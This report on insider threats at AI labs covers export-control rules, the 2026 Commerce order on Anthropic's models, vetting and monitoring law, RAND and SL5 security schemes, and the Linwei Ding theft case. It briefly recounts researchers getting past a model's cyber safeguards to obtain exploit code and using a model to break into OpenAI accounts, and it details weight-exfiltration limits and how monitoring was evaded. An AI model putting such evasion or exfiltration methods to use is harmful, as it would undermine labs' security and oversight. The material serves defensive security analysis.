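Employers have often misread "US person" in the export rules as "US citizen". In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had limited a document-review project to US citizens. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 the following year over job advertisements with similar restrictions. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023, after the department found that it had required permanent residents to show foreign passports before starting work. The department also sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had turned away refugees and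 asylees, but dropped the case in 2025.

These sums are small compared with the penalties for breaking the export rules. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a nervous compliance officer has good reason to exclude too many people.

### When a foreign employee needs a licence

If a company in California shows controlled chip technology to an engineer from India, American law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls on most civilian technology, goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The State Department, which has separate rules for military technology, considers every citizenship the person has ever held. Neither set of rules depends on ethnicity or relatives abroad, so a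 company can't use the rules to justify screening for them.

Chip manufacturers have worked under these rules for decades, usually with a technology control plan that sets out who may access which technology. AI companies find it harder to know what is controlled. A company can classify a file containing a chip recipe in advance, but a model can produce controlled information in answer to a question. Just Security gives the example of testing a model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, which could release such information to whoever runs the test.

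Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials read for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Nationals of some partner countries can use exceptions, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, and under the military rules the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them. A lab might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher out of certain weapons-related tests, which is a much narrower restriction than barring the researcher from the company's models altogether.

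### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

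At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not, and wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

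Because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, it turned both models off for every customer, and its foreign employees lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

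Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the code in the Amazon report. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

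On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The passage Axios quotes from his letter does not distinguish between Anthropic's employees by country, so a Chinese engineer and a British one regained access at the same time. This makes it hard to believe that the employees had been the main worry. Mythos 5 also had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which was still off limits.

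Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

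The order's legality is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or used a concern about certain countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

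These objections are stronger for customers, who send questions and receive answers, than for some employees. An engineer who can open the weights or the source code has the technology itself. If the government put frontier weights on its control list, giving her that access would look like an ordinary deemed export.

For now the list gives labs little guidance. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Its replacement covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. It targets those companies as customers, not a lab's staff. In August, five Democratic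 senators had asked the administration to explain its policy on access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

A broader ban also remains possible. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and left the idea out of an executive order in early June only after the industry objected. If such a ban had the force of law, employers who followed it could fall within the security exceptions in Title VII and section 1324b, but those exceptions would not protect a company that barred its foreign staff on its own initiative.

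### Background checks and the candidate's right to know

California, where most frontier labs are headquartered, regulates background checks through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). An employer that pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

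Lyons of the 2430 Group told the Senate that the Californian law in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". This is a reasonable objection when a foreign state has sent the candidate, because the candidate's handlers could learn from the report which detail gave the candidate away. Lyons wants Congress to override the law so that technology companies can run such checks.

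But ICRAA allows the checks, and its effect is narrower than Lyons suggests. Employers don't need to give notice or get consent when they already suspect the person of wrongdoing. The act also deals mainly with outside investigators. A company that does its own research has to hand over copies of certain public records, such as convictions and court judgments, but not its analysts' opinions. Labs that hire former intelligence officers to do this research can therefore disclose less than a small firm that buys a report.

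To achieve what Lyons wants, Congress would have to change the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act as well as override California's ICRAA. The federal act also requires consent to most reports that employers buy, and an employer must give the person a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it.

Candidates have an interest in seeing the report to correct errors as well as to protect their privacy. If an analyst has confused two researchers with similar names, the candidate may be the only one who can spot the mistake. A candidate who never learns of it could be rejected for one job after another because of it.

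Just Security proposes overriding only the procedural rules that obstruct these checks, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Alternatively, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the information and send the company a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but a rejected candidate would know even less about the evidence. In the government's own clearance system, by contrast, a contractor's employee who loses a clearance normally receives a written statement of reasons, as detailed as security allows, and can respond to it. Any law that lets AI companies keep their checks secret should provide at least the same explanation and chance to respond.

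### How closely a company may watch its staff

American law leaves employers fairly free to monitor their own systems. Federal wiretap law generally bans intercepting messages without consent, which companies obtain through the policies staff accept when they join. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. Employers have less freedom to monitor private accounts and personal phones, and in California everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it. Federal labour law also protects employees who discuss pay or working conditions with one another, so a company can't use its security tools to look for union organisers.

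California has gone further than most states. Its privacy act gives employees of larger companies a right to know what data the company collects about them. From January 2027, new rules will require notice and other safeguards when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. These rules may still apply to a company that uses human analysts if the analysts accept whatever the software recommends.

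In Europe the employer has to justify the monitoring itself. The European Court of Human Rights set out the main tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. Courts must ask whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, what reason the employer had for it, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. The decision binds Britain as well as the EU's members. Under data protection law in both places, employers should also collect only the data they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and assess the risks to staff before starting intensive monitoring. Employees' consent is rarely enough to justify monitoring, because few feel free to refuse.

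A European chip company could probably log the downloads of the engineer who took 42 design files, compare them with her usual number and ask her about them, provided it had told staff about this monitoring. Recording every key she pressed would be harder to justify. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court threw out evidence from a keystroke recorder that an employer had installed without any concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct, and the employee kept his job. European law permits some secret monitoring once a real suspicion exists. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket that was losing large amounts of stock, partly because the filming lasted only ten days.

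A company may also need the agreement of its employees' representatives. A German works council, which staff elect, has a say over any technical system that can monitor behaviour or performance. Dutch law gives works councils a similar right of consent, which matters to ASML. Negotiations can delay a new tool by months, but they can also produce a useful deal in which the council accepts close logging of design files and the company promises never to use the logs to judge how hard people work. Staff who trust that promise are probably more willing to report a colleague.

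These rules make it harder to review departing employees. Searching the last 60 or 120 days of someone's activity requires logs for everyone, since the company doesn't know who will resign. A European employer has to justify keeping those logs that long, which is easier for the servers that hold model weights than for ordinary email.

### Whistleblowers and leak hunts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train the largest AI models. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies with revenue above $500 million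 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, as well as an engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but it makes an exception for employers' rules on trade secrets. Federal law partly fills that gap by giving anyone immunity from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. None of these laws gives general protection to someone who sends documents to a newspaper.

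A search for a leaker can easily expose an employee whose disclosure the law protects. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab skipped a safety test, and the lab searches its logs for everyone who opened the test results. The search turns up 30 names, including a safety researcher who never spoke to the newspaper but sent the results to the attorney general. If her manager sees this in the file and later cuts her bonus, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have cut the bonus anyway.

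A company can get into trouble for an investigation even if it finds nothing. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. They failed, but British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018. Banking has stricter rules than AI research, but the same temptation exists in any company where an executive can tell the security team whom to look for.

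The company can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what it is looking for. A search for messages to a reporter is less risky than a search for everyone who seemed worried about a test. A lawyer outside the security team can review the results and remove lawful reports before any manager sees a name. The company should also check its data-loss prevention rules. A rule that blocks all uploads of safety documents will also block an upload to the attorney general, and SB 53 forbids rules that prevent protected reports.

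Whistleblowers can also help a company or the government find spies. Lyons proposes cash rewards or immigration benefits for people who report foreign espionage from the inside, including those who have taken part in it.

### Pressure and help from Washington

On 29 April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies about Chinese espionage: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Banks's office published the text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked each company how it vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach its model weights, and whether it would tell the government about a suspected theft. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how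 many of them can reach the weights, and which jobs are closed to them.

A lawyer would struggle with the last of these questions. A company that names jobs it closes to Chinese nationals may be admitting to discrimination if no government rule requires the closure, but saying it has no such jobs may look careless to two senators who have just cited a report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy. The company would do better to describe the access controls and checks that apply to everyone in a sensitive post, and to list separately any cases that need an export licence.

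Even counting employees by citizenship is awkward. Every American employer collects proof of each new employee's right to work, but federal law doesn't let employers use those forms for unrelated purposes. They need separate records for export control, and General Motors got into trouble for combining the two processes. The senators asked the nine companies to reply by late May, but none appears to have published a reply.

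The government has also offered help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint security research and "assisting with personnel vetting". An agency could tell a company that an applicant's sponsor is a front for a foreign military, which a search of public records might not reveal.

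The memorandum leaves open who would see the agencies' information, what standard they would apply, and whether a rejected employee could respond. It probably doesn't give employers much legal protection either. Title VII's security exception applies to people who fail a requirement imposed by the government, and a voluntary offer of help is not such a requirement. If a lab followed an agency's advice to keep an engineer away from its model weights, it might still have to show a court that it acted on her conduct or her ties, not on her birthplace. The agency may refuse to let the lab use the evidence it would need to show this.

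## How AI labs match vetting and access to the harm a person could do

An AI lab that may have to justify its decisions in court is better off assessing each job before the person in it. The lab works out how much damage someone in that job could do, then sets the background checks, access and monitoring to match. Everyone in the same job goes through the same process, wherever they were born. The US government grades its own jobs this way, and AI companies can now use two scales written for them, one for company-wide security and one for individual jobs.

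### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a company could probably stop. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 covers criminal gangs, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

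RAND's scale therefore addresses insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND described them as one of the biggest risks for a company that stops at SL2. Such a company may have encrypted its weights and given everyone a hardware security key, but an engineer with permission to open the weights can still take them.

To reach SL3, a company needs an insider-threat programme and a way for staff to report security risks. It also has to tell staff that it monitors their work with the weights, plant decoys, and hire outside testers who try to steal the weights as an insider would. RAND puts most emphasis on cutting the number of people with access and limiting what that access lets them do. At SL3 nobody reads the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff instead use software that works with the weights without revealing them. A product team sends the model text and gets text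 back, while a researcher training the model further can send in data and receive the results of the calculation. The security team has to review these tools carefully, since an insider could use a badly designed one to extract the weights a little at a time.

Some researchers need to run code that nobody has approved in advance. RAND suggests giving them a secure server that limits how much data can leave it. One of its examples allows 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. Another, much looser example allows each researcher a gigabyte a month and caps the number of researchers at 50. RAND also warns that a thief might take a compressed copy with only 4 bits per weight, which would be 250 gigabytes if the one-terabyte original uses 16. Under the looser limit, one researcher would need about 21 years to remove that copy, but 50 accounts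 together would need only five months. One attacker controlling 50 accounts is more plausible than 50 thieves in one company, so the cap on accounts matters as much as the limit on each.

SL4 adds limits built into the hardware, a delay to review data before it leaves, and a ban on personal devices near the servers. The company also occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and it vets investors and others with influence over it. At SL5 everyone works under supervision, and even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. The company also protects executives and staff who handle sensitive material, since an attacker may threaten them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Current best practice at frontier labs still falls short, according to the Institute for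 Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

These levels summarise expert opinion, and no one has measured how many insiders a company at SL3 stops. RAND interviewed about 30 people, two of whom specialised in insider threats. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level, particularly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that restricted software makes the choice easier, because researchers can keep using the model after losing the ability to copy it.

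### Five grades for staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, has the most detailed scheme for individual jobs. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a lab assigns every post a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the model weights. It reviews the level every year and whenever the duties change significantly.

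| Level | Background checks | What the holder agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Also two-person approval and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Form and interviews | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

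Monitoring increases with the level too. At the lowest level the lab periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts, and at the highest it closely monitors what custodians do on the isolated systems that hold the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secured rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A senior researcher at SenL-4 needs an escort, who logs what the researcher does. At least one custodian must help approve any operation on the weights.

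The duties at SenL-3 are sensible because they make hiding a tie a breach of the rules at any nationality.

The scheme is only partly graded, though. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form that applicants for US security clearances complete, so even a receptionist would have to hand over a detailed personal history. The interval between checks falls only from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 at SenL-5. Staff who can't get near the weights could fill in a shorter form without making the weights less secure. The lab would then hold less personal data that an intruder could steal. Intruders took completed SF-86 forms from the US Office of Personnel Management in what RAND calls the largest breach of federal data in history.

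Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of a government clearance that a private company can manage, but they don't know whether it is strong enough. Labs may also need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. The draft doesn't settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, and staff in overseas offices, to an equivalent standard. This is a serious gap because the field recruits so many of its best people abroad. A lab that can check an American's history in a week but can hardly check a foreigner's at all will be tempted to judge people by their citizenship instead. Thiergart and colleagues also aren't sure that privacy law in California and Illinois allows the monitoring they want.

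*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security, also includes government help with vetting. It does not place this among the ten most important areas, which include technical protections such as tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. That ranking is defensible, because better hardware protects the weights from everyone, including people who pass every check.

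### Looking at contacts instead of passports

Labs can also copy the technology control plans that chip and defence companies use for export-controlled work. Just Security lists the elements the Commerce Department looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Because a model can produce controlled information on request, Just Security proposes that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would also help a lab that wants to report a violation it has discovered.

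For the screening, Just Security points to section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. Under it, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. The employer can rely on a clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct suggesting the technology might end up there.

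The section was written for organisations outside the United States that receive American military technology, so it does not exempt an American lab from needing a licence. A lab can still use the section's test of substantive contacts in its own vetting. Under that test, a French engineer with a consulting contract in Shenzhen would have a substantive contact with China, but a Canadian who left Shanghai at age four and has no family or business there would not.

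The test is fairer than a nationality rule, but it isn't neutral, because an engineer who phones her mother in Chengdu every Sunday counts as being in continuing contact with a Chinese national. The lab should give far more weight to payments and official contacts than to family, and ask everyone in the same role the same questions.

For the few most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting the guidelines that US officials use to decide on security clearances. The guidelines cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other factors. A reviewer weighs all the factors together, so an engineer who has relatives abroad but raises no other concerns can still pass.

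### Three employees with the same contract

Suppose a lab with 3,000 staff employs a web developer, an evaluator who tests unreleased models, and an engineer who can move model weights between data centres. Each visits parents in China every year and receives $2,000 a month for advising a Chinese university.

The web developer maintains the public website. He could deface it or leak some customers' details, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't give anyone a frontier model. Under Just Security's proposal, the lab checks his immigration status and whether he is on a government list of restricted people. Its ordinary rules on outside work cover the contract, and it has no reason to ask about his holidays.

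This only works if he can't reach anything more sensitive. If his login also opens the code used to train models, he has the access of a researcher but has only been vetted as a web developer. The lab could investigate his contacts, but removing the access, which he doesn't need, would be cheaper and kinder.

The evaluator's job is to ask a model about dangerous biology or computer attacks, possibly with its safeguards off. She can't copy the model, but she could pass on its answers, so the lab has good reason to review her substantive contacts. It asks who pays for the advice, what it covers, and whether the university works with the Chinese military. Depending on the answers, it might approve the contract, limit it or ask her to end it. The lab also logs her questions to the model and compares them with the test plan.

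If an employee is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, export law may require the lab to keep her off weapons-related tests, even if its review of her finds nothing wrong.

The engineer could hand over the entire model, so the lab should require him to give up the contract before he starts. It interviews him and people who know him, looks at his finances, and repeats the checks while he holds the post. He tells the lab before he travels. The lab tells him whom to call if anyone threatens his parents, and it sets up the system so that he can't copy the weights without a colleague's approval. The approval requirement makes it reasonable to give him the job despite the risk to his family.

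An engineer from Texas with the same contract would have to give it up too.

### Why narrow access makes theft easier to detect

Suppose one person at this lab is trying to steal the weights, and the monitoring software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent people over a year. If all 3,000 employees can reach the weights, the software flags about 30 innocent people, and a flagged person has a 3% chance of being the thief. If only 20 can reach them and the thief is one of the 20, the software flags an innocent person about once every five years, and a flagged person has an 83% chance of being the thief.

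That comparison assumes the group contains a thief however small it gets, which fits a foreign intelligence service that recruits whoever has access, but not thieves who act on their own. If those thieves are spread evenly through the workforce, a group of 20 will usually contain none, and precision will be no better than before. But the lab will still have far fewer alerts to check, and an analyst who gets one a month has time to find out what happened.

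Restricting access also makes unusual activity easier for monitoring software to detect. Researchers' downloads vary so much that a large theft may look like the start of an experiment, but very few people ever have a reason to copy a model's full weights. If each legitimate copy requires a written request, the software can raise an alert for any copy without one. This works from an employee's first day because the software doesn't need to learn their habits.

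Two-person approval reduces the risk further. In Nevo's calculation, each person with access has a 2% chance of being a leaker, so a group of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Cutting the group to 20 reduces this to 33%. If making a copy takes two people, a theft requires at least two leakers among those 20, and the chance of that is 6%. The two would still have to find each other. Thiergart and colleagues build on government guidance that suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

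The 6% figure holds only if people become leakers independently of each other and the second person checks what they are approving. An approver who gets thirty requests a day from friends will soon approve them without looking, and then one leaker is enough to cause a leak. Narrow access also helps here, because a lab that makes few copies can ask for a proper explanation of each.

### What labs promise

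Some published promises have fallen well short of these schemes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind's plan, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, to apply only SL2 security to models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insiders. He found no commitment to specific security measures in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led the work on RAND's levels, so he is judging the companies by his own scale. Later versions of both frameworks may contain stronger commitments.

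He blames incentives rather than ignorance. A lab suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, similarly wrote on X that AI leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure.

A lab may do more in practice than its framework requires. Wilkins, summarising a Financial Times report in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, writes that by mid-2025 OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to smaller groups of staff, a practice it calls "information tenting". The limits applied to conversations as well as files, so staff could discuss some projects only in certain rooms. The company also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked its computers from connecting to outside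 systems without approval. These measures, along with the staff training on spies and whiteboards, suggest that OpenAI takes insider threats seriously.

### What employees and outsiders describe

A Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes much more open access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where a motivated insider could have found it. Three of the five also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often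 modified.

These complaints began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and later shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's systems. Some of the employees who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about those concerns.

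OpenAI disputes this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. It now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed. A spokesperson said the company's recent actions, which followed the discovery of a recording device in a conference room, show that its security programme works. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of securing the internal systems, and one said that in August he moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work.

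Both accounts could be largely true. A company can tightly restrict a few projects and leave everything else open to anyone with a login. The former employees' complaints are mainly about research and code, while OpenAI's firmest assurance is about weights. Ideas are harder to guard than weights, so a lab would probably secure weights first. But moving a quarter of the production engineers to security in 2026 suggests that much work remained.

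The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. The break-in independently supports the employees' worry about the repository, because an outsider with an employee's account can see whatever the employee can. It doesn't show that anyone could have reached the weights.

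Anthropic has had a similar problem. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into the company and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. But Anthropic said the data consisted of business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts.

### Who checks the labs

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's head of information security, contributed to the draft SL5 Standard, but their contributions do not commit either company to following it. A lab that follows the draft could still have its own chief security officer certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance.

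The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better methods for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important area for work. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Better audits are still needed, because a lab's customers and the public can't inspect its access lists themselves.

Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack the most important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's login, and require the company to fix what they find. This would test whether access controls can stop someone who has passed vetting. The attacks would be expensive and intrusive, and some labs would hesitate to give the government such close access to their models.

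A lab could publish the number of people who can copy its weights. Senators Grassley and Banks requested this number, among other figures, apparently without getting a public answer. Publishing it would give little help to a thief, and readers could compare it with the low tens of people that some of RAND's experts recommended.

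## How insiders at AI and chip companies were found

When the engineer Linwei Ding began copying secrets from Google in May 2022, the company already had many of the controls that security experts recommend. It logged file transfers, ran data-loss prevention software, and restricted files to staff who needed them for their work. Google still took about 19 months to discover the copying. By contrast, OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room about two days after one of its engineers allegedly put it there.

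### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) had put the number at more than 500. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. At the trial, prosecutors said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The jury convicted Ding of the thefts.

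About three weeks after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build the kind of data-centre software he worked on at Google. His contract barred outside work that competed with Google's business, and he did not tell Google about either company.

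He was much less discreet in China. On 24 November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Five days later he sent a company chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. This time Google noticed, and an investigator spoke to him on 8 December. He said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's information, but did not mention the files he had taken earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

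Google learned about the investor conference around 29 December. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment how the company found out. It could have been through a colleague, an investor or an internet search. Google cut off Ding's access, locked his laptop, reviewed his past activity and found the uploads from May 2022 onwards. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

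### What Google could have noticed sooner

Google had logs of Ding's activity throughout those 19 months. Its software didn't detect the early uploads, partly because he had disguised them. But once investigators had a reason to read the logs, they found the uploads quickly.

Google's investigator had good reason to search for earlier uploads three weeks earlier, when Ding admitted to the December upload. His explanation was plausible, since people do keep copies of their work to show what they have done, and most who say so are probably telling the truth. But the investigator accepted it without searching. Google had Ding sign a statement that he no longer had the material, and he learned that the company was looking at him. Prosecutors said he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, so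 he did this after signing the statement.

Google also missed a false alibi at first. A colleague helped Ding appear to be at his Californian office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. Google's security system is designed to detect when a person's badge and login are in different places, but the indictment does not mention such an alert for those days. On 29 December, investigators uncovered the deception from camera footage. Ding had signed the statement on one of the false dates, so Google might have caught the lie then if the investigator had asked where he was and checked the answer.

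Reviewing his last weeks at work would have helped only if the reviewer had followed up on what the review found. His last day was to be 5 January 2024, so the 60-day window discussed earlier would have included the December upload. But he had finished uploading the first thousand files 248 days before he was due to leave. Even a review of the last 130 days would have missed all of those files, and Moore and colleagues found little benefit in looking back further than that. If a review of a departing employee finds one suspicious transfer, the company should therefore extend the review to the person's whole employment.

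Ding's five months in China are weaker evidence, because many honest employees visit family there. Google tells staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically limits the network access of anyone travelling to China. His undisclosed companies were a much better clue. Zhisuan had existed for at least six months when Google learned of it, and Ding had been presenting it to strangers. A search of business records might have found it, although searching for every employee would be expensive.

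Ding is a Chinese citizen, so a screen for Chinese nationals would have flagged him when Google hired him, along with every other Chinese engineer at the company. He became a permanent resident in 2021, so a screen based on export law's definition of a foreign person would no longer have flagged him when he began copying files in 2022.

### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria thought Ding had at most developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven theft convictions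 stand. Older accounts, including Lyons's Senate testimony and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, describe him as guilty on all fourteen counts.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The law allowed up to ten years for each theft count, but the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned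 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

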